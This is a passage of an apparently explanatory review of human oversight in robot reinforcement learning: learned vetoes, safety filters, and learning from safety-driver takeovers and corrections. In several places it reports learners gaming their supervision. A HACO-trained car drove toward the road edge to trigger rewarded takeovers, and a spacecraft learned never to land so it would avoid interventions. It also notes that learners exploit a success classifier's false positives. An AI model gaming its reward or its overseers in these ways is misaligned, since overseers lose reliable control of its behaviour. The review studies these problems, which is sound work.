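Some proposals in the 2017 paper reduce $N_{\text{cat}}$, for example by having people explain why an action is catastrophic, so that the blocker can learn from fewer examples. Others reduce $\rho$ by making the learner seek out catastrophes early, while someone is watching. Faster learners could help or hurt, because they reach the full range of dangers sooner but also stop attempting them sooner.

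Another proposal is to give the learner a model that predicts the results of its actions. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried this in gridworlds, small maps where the learner moves one square at a time. On a map of an island surrounded by water, a blocker trained on 500 steps of a model-based learner's behaviour agreed with the person 78% of the time, compared with 57% for one trained on an ordinary learner's. With blockers trained on 1,000 steps, the model-based learner had 22 catastrophes and the ordinary one had 157. But the model-based learner was already safer without a blocker, with 100 catastrophes against 188, so better blocking accounts for only part of the difference.

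A predictive model also lets people judge dangerous behaviour that never happens. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), people explored a simulated 3D arena for 160 hours while trying not to fall off its edge. The researchers trained a model to predict what the player would see, and people then spent 10 hours rating clips generated by the model, including dangerous ones. The resulting learner collected two of three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining falls were by human players collecting the data. The method reduced the time spent judging danger, but the safe exploration took 16 times as long as the judging.

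### Asking only in unfamiliar situations: Parenting

The person could also rest while the learner is in familiar surroundings. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) presents an algorithm for this. Before each step, the learner checks how often it has already asked for help in similar surroundings. If it has asked $f$ times, it asks again with probability $p^{f}$. With $p = 0.5$, it always asks the first time, half the time after one question and an eighth of the time after three. With $p = 0.99$, it keeps asking for much longer.

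When the learner pauses, it proposes two actions. The "parent" picks one, accepts either, or rejects both, in which case the learner proposes another pair. The algorithm trains the policy directly on these answers, so the learner can find out that the rejected actions are bad without trying them.

Frye and Feige counted deaths by drowning in a gridworld before the learner found the best route, averaged over 1,000 runs:

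| Method | Deaths during training | Questions before acting | Questions about recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback only after acting | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Parenting, $p = 0.5$ | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, $p = 0.99$ | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The second and fourth methods asked about the same number of questions, but asking before acting prevented almost all the deaths.

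The parent was a computer program that always answered correctly. Surroundings counted as similar if the four neighbouring squares had the same contents, so the learner soon knew every combination. A robot with cameras would need a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar scenes. Saunders and colleagues had warned that such a detector must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, because nobody would be watching to catch the mistake.

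Parenting also has the parent judge recorded clips, so that the learner can outperform the parent. In a plant-watering gridworld, the parent's own strategy watered about two plants per attempt. After the parent compared progressively longer clips, the learner watered nearly as many plants as ordinary reinforcement learning, which watered more than five.

However, an unfamiliar situation is not necessarily a dangerous one. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) shows that in simulated driving, a learner's uncertainty does not always match the moments when a person would intervene, such as when the car in front suddenly turns. Its algorithm instead learns to imitate the person's decisions to intervene. In *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), a general model estimates the robot's progress, and the robot calls for help based on that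 estimate. Across eight simulated and real tasks, the policy's success rate without help rose throughout training. Both systems ask the person for corrections, not just vetoes.

### No pause and no harmless substitute

A person can pause an Atari game while judging an action, but can't do this with a moving robot arm. The robot that plugged in the Ethernet cable received 50 commands a second, so a person who needed 0.8 seconds to judge a command would be 40 commands behind. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), the lead researcher said that even safety drivers can struggle to intervene in time, and that other robotics tasks might be similar. He added that people may never be able to hand over completely to the blocker if new situations keep appearing late in training.

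Robots also don't always have a safe replacement action like "up" in Pong. In *HazardArena* (2026), a vision-language model either lets a robot arm's action through or makes the arm hold still. Holding still is a reasonable default for an arm bolted to a table, but a walking robot that freezes can fall over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's emergency stop cannot just cut the power, because the robot has to keep its balance while stopping. The system in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) estimates in two ways whether a stop is still possible, and switches to a controlled fall if either estimate is unfavourable.

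*FAITH* (2026) covers the case in which every available action is bad. Its filter normally makes the smallest change that keeps an action safe. If no safe action exists, it looks for the one with the least predicted harm. After a strong push, a humanoid controlled this way gave up its balance and fell away from where a person was standing. In a walking test, the filter achieved a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the reward earned without it. The researchers also demonstrated the policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

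### A learned veto on a real robot arm

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) avoided both the time pressure and the need for a fixed substitute. Their robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They recorded 1,300 attempts, mostly random movements, but also 150 deliberate spills. They then labelled the recorded images by hand, marking only visible failures, so nobody had to judge an action before it happened.

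From the recordings, the system learned to predict the results of actions in terms of $z$, a compressed summary of the camera images. A classifier $\ell(z)$ is negative when a spill has happened. The system then works backwards from the spills to the moments when they became unavoidable:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(z')\right]\right\}$$

If $V$ is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The filter checks the robot's proposed action 15 times a second. It predicts where the action would lead and, if $V$ there is too low, replaces the action with the one that has the highest $V$. In a simulated task with blocks, $V$ was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

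On the same task, Nakamura and colleagues compared this filter with a risk critic of the kind used in Recovery RL. Without a filter, the robot knocked over a block in 36% of 50 attempts. The risk critic lowered that to 28% with a loose threshold and 22% with a strict one, but the strict threshold left 70% of attempts unfinished. The new filter lowered the rate to 20% and left no attempts unfinished.

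On the real arm, a policy trained to grab the bag by the wrong end spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four spills, only one Skittle fell out. A well-trained policy performed equally well with and without the filter. But the filter failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which were stiffer than the Skittles bags in its training data. As in Road Runner, it had learned from too narrow a range of situations.

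Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tried to fix this by treating unfamiliar situations as failures. They trained several predictive models on the same data and measured how much their predictions differed. If the predictions for an action differ by more than a threshold, the filter steers the robot away as it would from a known hazard. They tested the filter on a real arm playing Jenga, where the training data cannot include every way for the tower to fall. The threshold has a statistical guarantee only that the filter will rarely flag familiar situations as unfamiliar. It does not provide the limit on missed new hazards that Saunders and colleagues required.

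Vetoes can also interfere with the task. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reports that a filter may refuse safe actions because its compressed summary makes safe and unsafe situations look the same. Of three designs, the one with a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes how a filter's substitute actions can push a vision-language-action model into situations missing from its demonstrations, where it fails. The proposed remedy is more varied demonstrations.

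### Vetoes as a training signal

Nakamura and colleagues applied their filter to trained policies and to people steering the arm. *ShieldVLA* (2026) instead uses learned danger estimates during training. A vision-language model, not a person, rates the danger in each image against written criteria, and a safety critic learns from the ratings. When the critic's danger estimate is low enough, the policy trains on the task reward. Otherwise, it trains only to become safer. The finished robot runs without a blocker. The Pong results suggest that this would be riskier if the robot kept learning after deployment.

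Saunders and colleagues' learner also received the game score as a reward. A robot may have no such reward, and then the vetoes alone do not define the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The spacecraft can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never landing, and a learner trained only to avoid interventions learned never to land. A supervisor who steps in only to prevent disasters leaves many useless behaviours open, and ruling them all out would require vetoing every action except the best one.

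Their remedy is to start from a policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, perhaps from demonstrations, and to penalise the learner for moving away from it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability that the supervisor stops the action, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's, and $\omega$ sets the weight of that difference. The spacecraft trained this way landed. The method improved the starting policy with a wide range of supervisors, and its advantage was clearest when they intervened rarely or their vetoes carried little information about the task. It still depends on what $\pi_0$ can already do, because the vetoes never show the learner how to land.

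## Learning to drive from a safety driver's takeovers

A safety driver's takeover both stops the car and shows it a better action, but an early experiment on a real car used only the stop. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at the self-driving company Wayve taught a small electric car to follow a lane, rewarding it only for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. They presented the result as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized autonomous car.

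### Distance as the only reward

The car was a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seater with one camera on the roof. The policy received the camera image, the speed and the steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. The algorithm, *deep deterministic policy gradients* (DDPG), is a standard off-policy method with an actor and a critic. Each attempt ran as follows:

1. The car started in the centre of the lane and followed its current policy, with random noise added to the actions.
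2. At every step it earned a reward equal to its forward speed.
3. The safety driver took control when the car had left the lane and could not recover, which ended the attempt. Exceeding 10 km/h also ended it.
4. While the driver steered back to the centre of the lane, the algorithm made 250 updates, which took about 25 seconds.

A takeover carried no penalty. It only cut off the reward still to come, through the critic's target:

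$$r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,Q(s',a')$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the attempt has just ended and 0 otherwise. Kendall and colleagues used a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9. If the car earns 1 per step, driving on indefinitely without a takeover is then worth 10. A drive that ends in a takeover after 20 steps is worth 8.8, and one that ends after five steps is worth 4.1. The car could also avoid takeovers by staying parked, like the spacecraft that learned never to land, but it would earn nothing.

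Training and testing took place on the same 250 m of private road:

| Policy | Training attempts | Distance driven in training | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | None | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | None | None | 11 |
| Reinforcement learning from raw images | 35 | 299 m | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning from compressed images | 11 | 196 m | 15 minutes | 0 |

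A second network produced the compressed images. It had learned to summarise each image in a few numbers during five attempts of random driving. With its help, the car learned to drive the road after covering less than the road's full length in total, in attempts that averaged 18 m.

These are each method's best results, from low-speed driving on a single road, and the researchers had already tuned the algorithm's settings in a simulator. The experiment shows that the timing of takeovers can be enough to teach steering, but not that the car could have followed a different road.

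Kendall and colleagues also described how takeovers become rarer as the car improves, so the learner gets less and less information from the reward. The reward also doesn't include a destination, so a car with a choice of routes might avoid difficult turns. The following year, Wayve (2019) described work that focused on copying human driving instead.

### Copying the corrections

The 2018 algorithm did not use how the driver steered out of trouble. DAgger could use that information, but it asks the expert to give the correct action while the learner drives. In one version, a weighted random choice at each step determines whether the car follows the expert's command or the learner's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this switching makes the data worse, because the car seems to respond late and the driver starts to overcorrect.

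In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the driver decides when to take the wheel and when to hand it back. The algorithm records the driver's actions only while the driver is in control, adds them to the original demonstrations, and retrains the policy by behaviour cloning.

Kelly and colleagues had a car weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from 10,000 demonstrated steps and collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger collected fewer in the final round because the car hardly needed help. The researchers then tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. Over 5,000 steps, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle. The DAgger policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was too short to be statistically conclusive.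 However, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

The researchers also used the takeovers to set a safety threshold. Their policy consisted of several networks, and the disagreement between the networks' outputs served as a measure of uncertainty. The algorithm recorded the uncertainty at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get the threshold. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold collided 12 times as often per metre as cars that started below it. A trained car could therefore switch to a more cautious controller when its uncertainty rose above the threshold, although the researchers left that for later work.

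*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people supervising a robot arm tend to step in when it struggles to enter a difficult stage of the task, and to hand back control once it is through. Their corrections are a small part of the data but matter most where the task is hardest, so the paper's method, *intervention-weighted regression* (IWR), gives them extra weight in training.

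### What it means when the driver does nothing

HG-DAgger discards everything the car did by itself, but a driver who watches and does nothing is also giving information. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduces Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), an algorithm based on the assumption that the car's behaviour is good enough whenever the driver leaves it alone. A takeover means the situation has become bad, and the driver's actions show how to get back to a good one.

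EIL writes these judgements as constraints on the value function, with $B$ as the level that counts as good enough:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\ge B && \text{while the driver leaves the car alone}\\
Q(s,a) &< B && \text{shortly before a takeover}\\
Q(s,a_h) &> Q(s,a') && \text{during a takeover, for every other action } a'
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $a_h$ is the driver's action. The algorithm adjusts $Q$ to violate these constraints as little as possible, and the car picks the action with the highest value. A car in the middle of the track can satisfy the first constraint in many ways, and the algorithm does not need to learn which is best. Spencer and colleagues argue that learning the best action everywhere would require asking the expert everywhere, and that learning actions that are good enough takes much less advice.

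EIL learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of steering. The real-world task, driving a small racing robot round a rectangular track, was simple. The one minute also excludes the time the expert spent watching, which EIL depends on because it treats the expert's inaction as approval.

Someone also has to choose how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Drivers react late, so the mistake comes before the takeover, and the car may still be in a bad position for the first moments of the correction. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes the bad stretch as beginning shortly before the driver takes over and ending shortly before the driver hands back control.

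### Learning to be taken over

Although the person steers well, rewarding the learner whenever the person is steering fails because it teaches the car to force takeovers. A series of papers from Bolei Zhou's research group explains this problem. The first, *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), introduced HACO, an algorithm that uses no task reward. During a takeover, HACO raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the car had proposed. When the researchers trained the car on these values alone, it drove straight for the edge of the road, because steps with a person at the wheel had high values and forcing a takeover led to more of them.

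With a fixed penalty for each takeover, the car never left its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a mistake and the takeover. By the time the safety driver acts, the car may already be correcting itself, and the penalty then falls on a good action.

HACO's penalty instead depends on how far the car's action $a_n$ and the person's action $a_h$ point in different directions:

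$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

Each action has two parts, steering and acceleration. If the car proposes (0.1, 0.5) and the person does (0.12, 0.4), the penalty is about 0.004. If the car proposes accelerating straight ahead and the person brakes, the penalty is 2, the maximum. The algorithm applies the penalty only at the first step of a takeover.

Li and colleagues tested HACO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. They trained on 50 scenes and tested on 50 others, with nobody supervising:

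| Method | Training steps | Crashes during training | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a crash penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% |
| Behaviour cloning from an hour of driving | 36,000 | None | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 64% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |

The HACO training took about 50 minutes, and the person steered for 28% of the steps. When the person stepped in less often but for longer, the success rate fell to 40%. The agent therefore seems to learn more from short, frequent takeovers, though the comparison included very few runs.

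### High values for the person, low values for the overridden action

The next algorithm in the series, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), simplifies the training. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, first considered a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for the overridden ones. The −1 is unusable because training a critic requires the outcome of each action, and the overridden actions were never carried out. Recovery RL avoids this problem by storing the rejected action with the outcome of its replacement. With only the +1, the learner again misbehaved to trigger takeovers.

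PVP therefore sets the values directly instead of deriving them from a reward:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L(Q) ={}& \mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\left[\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2\right]\\
&+ \mathbb{E}_{\text{all steps}}\left[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)^2\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line pulls the value of the person's action towards 1 and the value of the overridden action towards −1. The second is an ordinary critic update with the reward set to zero. It is applied to the car's own driving as well, which spreads the values to states where nobody intervened. With a discount of 0.99, a state ten steps before one with a value of 1 gets a value of about 0.90. Removing the second line cut the success rate in MetaDrive from 86% to 22%.

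PVP and EIL treat the steps before a takeover differently. PVP lowers the value of only the overridden action, and a step that leads into a dangerous state can still have a high value if the learner has learned how the person recovers from it. EIL also marks the steps just before the takeover as bad.

Peng and colleagues also drew half of each training batch from takeovers, however rare these had become, because the car otherwise lost the ability to perform brief manoeuvres such as pulling away from a standstill. They added no random noise to the car's actions. Such noise, which ordinary reinforcement learning depends on for exploration, can make a human supervisor less useful. Participants found a jittery car tiring to watch and hard to correct. In CARLA, another driving simulator, the car succeeded 20% of the time with random actions and 73% without them.

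The MetaDrive result took 40,000 steps, of which a person controlled about 14,600. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned to drive in 16 minutes with 1,200 steps of human control.

The rankings of these methods are tentative. HACO succeeded 83% of the time in its own tests but 14% of the time in PVP's comparison, even though people had controlled the car for more than twice as many steps. The first experiment used a steering wheel and the second a keyboard, and many of the comparisons are based on one or a few training runs. Differences between people, devices and runs could explain much of the gap.

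### Seven minutes of supervision on real robots

Most of this work used simulators to avoid putting people at risk. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, moved it to a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2. Their version, PVP4Real, keeps PVP's value loss and also trains the policy to copy the corrections:

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\big[\log \pi(a_h \mid s)\big], \qquad a \sim \pi(s)$$

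The first term favours high-value actions. The second favours the person's actions and keeps the policy close to behaviour the data covers.

The delivery robot learned to drive along a 20 m corridor past obstacles and walking people, using colour and depth images. Both robots also learned to follow a person across a car park at a distance of about 4 m, using the person's position in the camera image. The networks started untrained, except for a ready-made system that located the person. For each task, someone with a joystick supervised 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes. Including overheads, training took less than 15 minutes.

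The researchers compared PVP4Real with behaviour cloning from about 2,000 demonstrated steps, with 20 trials per test. The results include these:

| Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Corridor: passing fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor: passing a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor: stopping for someone who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |
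| Delivery robot: following someone who stops suddenly | 45% | 85% |
| Four-legged robot: following someone through a sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

The cloned policy lost sight of the person at a sharp turn that never occurred in training, and it turned the wrong way. Its demonstrations contained few moments when the person was out of view. With PVP4Real, the robot's own mistakes produced such moments, and the operator corrected them.

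This is strong evidence that robots learn more from takeovers than from the same number of demonstrated steps. It is weaker evidence that the value loss helps, because the real robots were not also trained with HG-DAgger or IWR, which only copy takeovers. The robot also still needs a supervisor, since it hit the person or got stuck in two of 20 trials of passing someone walking.

### Spreading one takeover over the next few steps

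A supervisor who takes over early enough keeps the car out of the worst states, so the data contains no corrections for those states. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with predicted states. Before the car acts, a simple model predicts its path over the next ten steps, or one second, if it repeated its current action. The supervisor sees this path on a screen and takes over for the next second if the path ends in a crash or off the road.

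The algorithm then assumes that the person would also have preferred the correction in the first $L$ predicted states, $\tilde{s}_1$ to $\tilde{s}_L$. For each one, it trains the policy with

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde{s}_i) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde{s}_i)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the person's action becomes more likely than the car's. As in PVP4Real, a second loss makes the policy copy the corrections themselves.

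If the car is heading for a traffic cone and the person steers left, the policy also learns to prefer steering left a few steps closer to the cone. But a gentle turn that avoids the cone from 10 m away may not avoid it from 2 m. $L$ therefore has to be large enough to include the dangerous states but small enough that the person's correction still works in them. In MetaDrive, four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best.

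With real people supervising, the method reached 76% success after 10,000 steps and 12 minutes, and people controlled 2,900 of those steps. PVP reached 46% with 4,900 steps of human control, and EIL reached 1% with 6,900. EIL's one-minute result on a small track evidently did not carry over to heavy traffic.

In tests with a simulated supervisor, copying only the real corrections gave a 42% success rate. Copying the same corrections in the predicted states as well lowered it to 36%, because some of them were wrong there. Training the policy to prefer them to the car's action raised it to 81%. Teaching the policy that a correction is better than the car's action seems safer than teaching it that the correction is right. Cai and colleagues ran all these tests in simulation. A simplified physics model that assumed other traffic stood still worked almost as well as the simulator's own predictions,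 but real traffic could be harder to predict.

### Takeovers when the car was doing nothing wrong

These methods mostly treat a takeover as evidence that the robot was wrong. Drivers also take over because the car passes a parked van more closely than they like, or because they do not trust it to brake. The effect on the learner depends on the algorithm:

| Method | What a needless takeover does |
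|---|---|
| Distance as reward | Lowers the value of acceptable driving that came before it |
| HG-DAgger | Adds an example of the person's driving, which is useful if the person drives well |
| EIL | Marks acceptable steps as bad |
| PVP | Pulls the value of an acceptable action towards −1 |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Marks an acceptable action as worse in several predicted states |

Mistaken takeovers affect HG-DAgger's policy the least because it learns only from what the person did, not from the fact that the person stepped in. The other methods learn more from each takeover, so a mistaken one misleads them more.

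Needless takeovers are likely to become a bigger problem as the car improves during training. Suppose a nervous driver makes ten needless takeovers an hour, while takeovers for real mistakes fall from 90 an hour to five. The needless ones then rise from 10% of all takeovers to 67%. PVP still draws half of each batch from takeovers, and HG-DAgger sets its doubt threshold entirely from the latest ones.

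Li and colleagues report one form of this bias in cars trained with HACO, which drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. Their supervisors usually braked to get the car out of trouble, so the car learned to favour braking. HACO's penalty for a takeover is small when the person drives much as the car had, but it does not protect against supervisors who brake unnecessarily.

Whether such caution is an error depends on what the car is supposed to learn. Peng and colleagues told participants to intervene in danger, when the car broke traffic rules, or whenever it drove in a way they would not. By that standard, a takeover caused by discomfort correctly reflects the driver's preferences. Some caution can even help learning. In Kendall and colleagues' simulator, ending attempts early led to a better policy. The bias matters more if the car is meant to drive better than its supervisor, or if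 one nervous person trains a car that other people will use.

The safety guarantee for PVP does not settle the matter. Peng and colleagues proved that the discounted number of undesired actions during training is at most

$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\,\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\kappa$ is the rate at which the person misses an undesired action, $\epsilon$ is the person's own error rate and $\psi$ is the share of steps with a takeover. A needless takeover by a perfect driver adds nothing to this bound, since $\epsilon$ is zero. Training stays safe, but the algorithm still learns from a false label, and the bound does not cover what the finished policy does.

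The simplest remedy is to let the driver cancel a takeover. Kendall and colleagues' car had an "undo" command that restored the policy to its state before the attempt, which the driver used, for example, when other people needed the road. This works for takeovers with an obvious outside cause, but a driver who stepped in out of mistrust cannot know whether the car would have braked in time. Showing the car's predicted path, as Cai and colleagues do, may prevent some of these takeovers, although their experiments do not measure that.

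Other researchers separate the decision to intervene from the quality of the correction. *RLIF* (2023) models a person who can tell that a robot is doing badly but may not be able to do much better, and its tests include real people supervising a robot that inserts a peg. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) compares two rules for when a supervising program steps in. The learner has little chance to outperform the program if it steps in whenever the learner acts differently, but can outperform it if it steps in only when it expects the learner's action to lead to a worse result. To follow the second rule, a human driver would have to tolerate unfamiliar driving that is likely to end well.

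Another approach treats takeovers as uncertain evidence. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) trains a policy together with a model of how interventions arise, so that both a takeover and its absence give information about the action. Pronovost and colleagues also use a probabilistic veto model, and some of their simulated supervisors react late. A probabilistic model can allow for a driver who is occasionally jumpy. But if the driver takes over every time the car passes a van at a safe but uncomfortable distance, the takeovers alone cannot show whether the cause was danger or discomfort.

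Many of these tests also use simulated supervisors that are more consistent than people. In PVP4Real's simulations, a trained policy takes over whenever its probability of choosing the learner's action is below a fixed threshold. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* rejects interactive imitation learning for ordinary drivers because they cannot be expected to intervene so consistently. Unlike takeovers, a separate task reward can show that the robot would have succeeded without help. Assembly robots can often get such a reward from a camera that checks whether the part is in place.

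## Demonstrating and correcting assembly tasks: HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning), which combines a camera-based task reward with human demonstrations and takeovers. The system learned to insert memory cards, assemble an IKEA shelf and fit a timing belt over pulleys. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice on the real robot. *Science Robotics* published the work in 2025, and researchers now often compare new methods with it.

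### What the operator does

For each new task, the operator works through these steps:

1. Choose the cameras, usually on the robot's wrist, and crop their images to the relevant area.
2. Steer the robot through the task with a 3D mouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists to move the gripper. Click a button whenever the task is complete. This yields about 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else, and takes around five minutes.
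3. Train a classifier on those images to recognise success.
4. Record 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task.
5. Start the training, watch the robot, and take over with the 3D mouse when necessary.

The operator takes over when the robot is heading for a state it cannot recover from, or when it keeps repeating something that does not work. This happens often early in training. According to the HIL-SERL project page, these early takeovers show ways of solving the task from many different positions. Takeovers became shorter and rarer as training went on, and had stopped by the end. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left the robot to explore.

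### A camera as the judge

The classifier gives a reward of 1 when it detects success and 0 otherwise. On test images, the classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. Because a learner uses the classifier's output ten times a second, even a small error rate could produce frequent wrong rewards.

Suppose the classifier mistakes an unfinished task for a finished one in 1% of frames, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false reward in a failed attempt of 100 frames, or ten seconds, is

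$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

To keep false rewards to 1% of failed attempts, the error rate would have to be about one frame in 10,000.

In practice the classifier's errors are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike. They cluster around particular poses, so fewer attempts may contain one. But a pose that the classifier reliably mistakes for success earns the same reward as success, and reinforcement learning tends to find it. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), HIL-SERL's predecessor, describes this risk and offers a remedy called VICE. VICE adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training data as an example of failure, then retrains the classifier.

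Overall accuracy also combines false rewards with missed successes. The memory-card classifier was 97% accurate, which would mean 36 mistakes on a test set with 200 successes and 1,000 failures. The classifier would wrongly reward between 0% of the unfinished frames, if all 36 mistakes were missed successes, and 3.6%, if all were false rewards. Luo and colleagues collected extra images of whichever mistakes they noticed.

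*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier with 95% precision before training could still make many mistakes during training. An operator corrects these mistakes with a foot pedal while the robot practises, and the system retrains the classifier on the corrections.

### The learner and its two losses

HIL-SERL uses an off-policy algorithm called RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. It trains a critic $Q$ and a policy $\pi$ with one loss each:

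$$
\begin{aligned}
L(Q) &= \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(Q(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[\bar{Q}(s',a')]\big)\Big)^2\right]\\
L(\pi) &= -\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first loss moves the critic towards its usual target. The target uses $\bar{Q}$, a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps it stable. The second loss favours actions with high estimated values. It also rewards varied actions so that the robot keeps exploring, where $\mathcal{H}$ measures the variety and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

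Human actions influence the policy only through the critic, which learns to assign high values to actions that lead to success. Neither loss trains the policy to copy the person, and discounting favours quick insertions, so the robot can become faster than its teacher.

Ball and colleagues made three main changes to a standard algorithm. They drew half of every training batch from the old data and half from the robot's new experience. They made many updates for each step the robot took, to use scarce data more fully, and trained a group of critics to limit the overfitting that so many updates can cause.

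The third change, *layer normalisation*, deals with runaway value estimates. The critic must often judge actions that nobody has tried. If it overestimates one of them, the error enters the target, raises other estimates, and can keep growing. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network so that

$$|Q(s,a)| \le \lVert w \rVert$$

where $w$ is the set of weights in the critic's last layer. An untried action can then hardly get a much higher value than the actions in the data. Ball and colleagues tested the combination on simulated benchmarks, where it performed up to 2.5 times as well as earlier methods.

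### Which data go where

HIL-SERL keeps two stores of data and draws half of each batch from each:

| Data | Demonstration buffer | Practice buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations recorded before training | Yes | No |
| The person's actions during a takeover | Yes | Yes |
| The robot's own actions | No | Yes |

This arrangement gives human actions extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the practice buffer 20,000, the algorithm draws each demonstrated step 10 times as often as each of the robot's own steps. It draws a step from a takeover 11 times as often, because that step is in both buffers.

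When a person takes over, HIL-SERL records their action and its result but, unlike PVP and EIL, does not treat the takeover as a judgement of what the robot was doing. Neither of its losses marks the robot's previous action as bad, so a nervous operator who takes over unnecessarily adds a harmless example rather than a false label. However, when a takeover is justified, HIL-SERL also ignores the evidence that the robot was doing something wrong.

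### A separate critic for the gripper

The policy's ordinary actions are continuous, such as moving two millimetres to the left. A gripper command is a choice between "open", "close" and "stay", and a network designed for continuous numbers approximates such choices poorly. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second critic just for the gripper. Its target is

$$r + \gamma\, Q'\Big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

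The current critic $Q$ picks the best next command, and a slowly updated copy $Q'$ estimates its value. One gripper has three possible commands, and two grippers have nine combinations. At each step the policy chooses the arm's movement, the gripper critic chooses the highest-valued command, and the robot carries out both. A small penalty for each gripper action discourages needless opening and closing.

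### How the controller limits force

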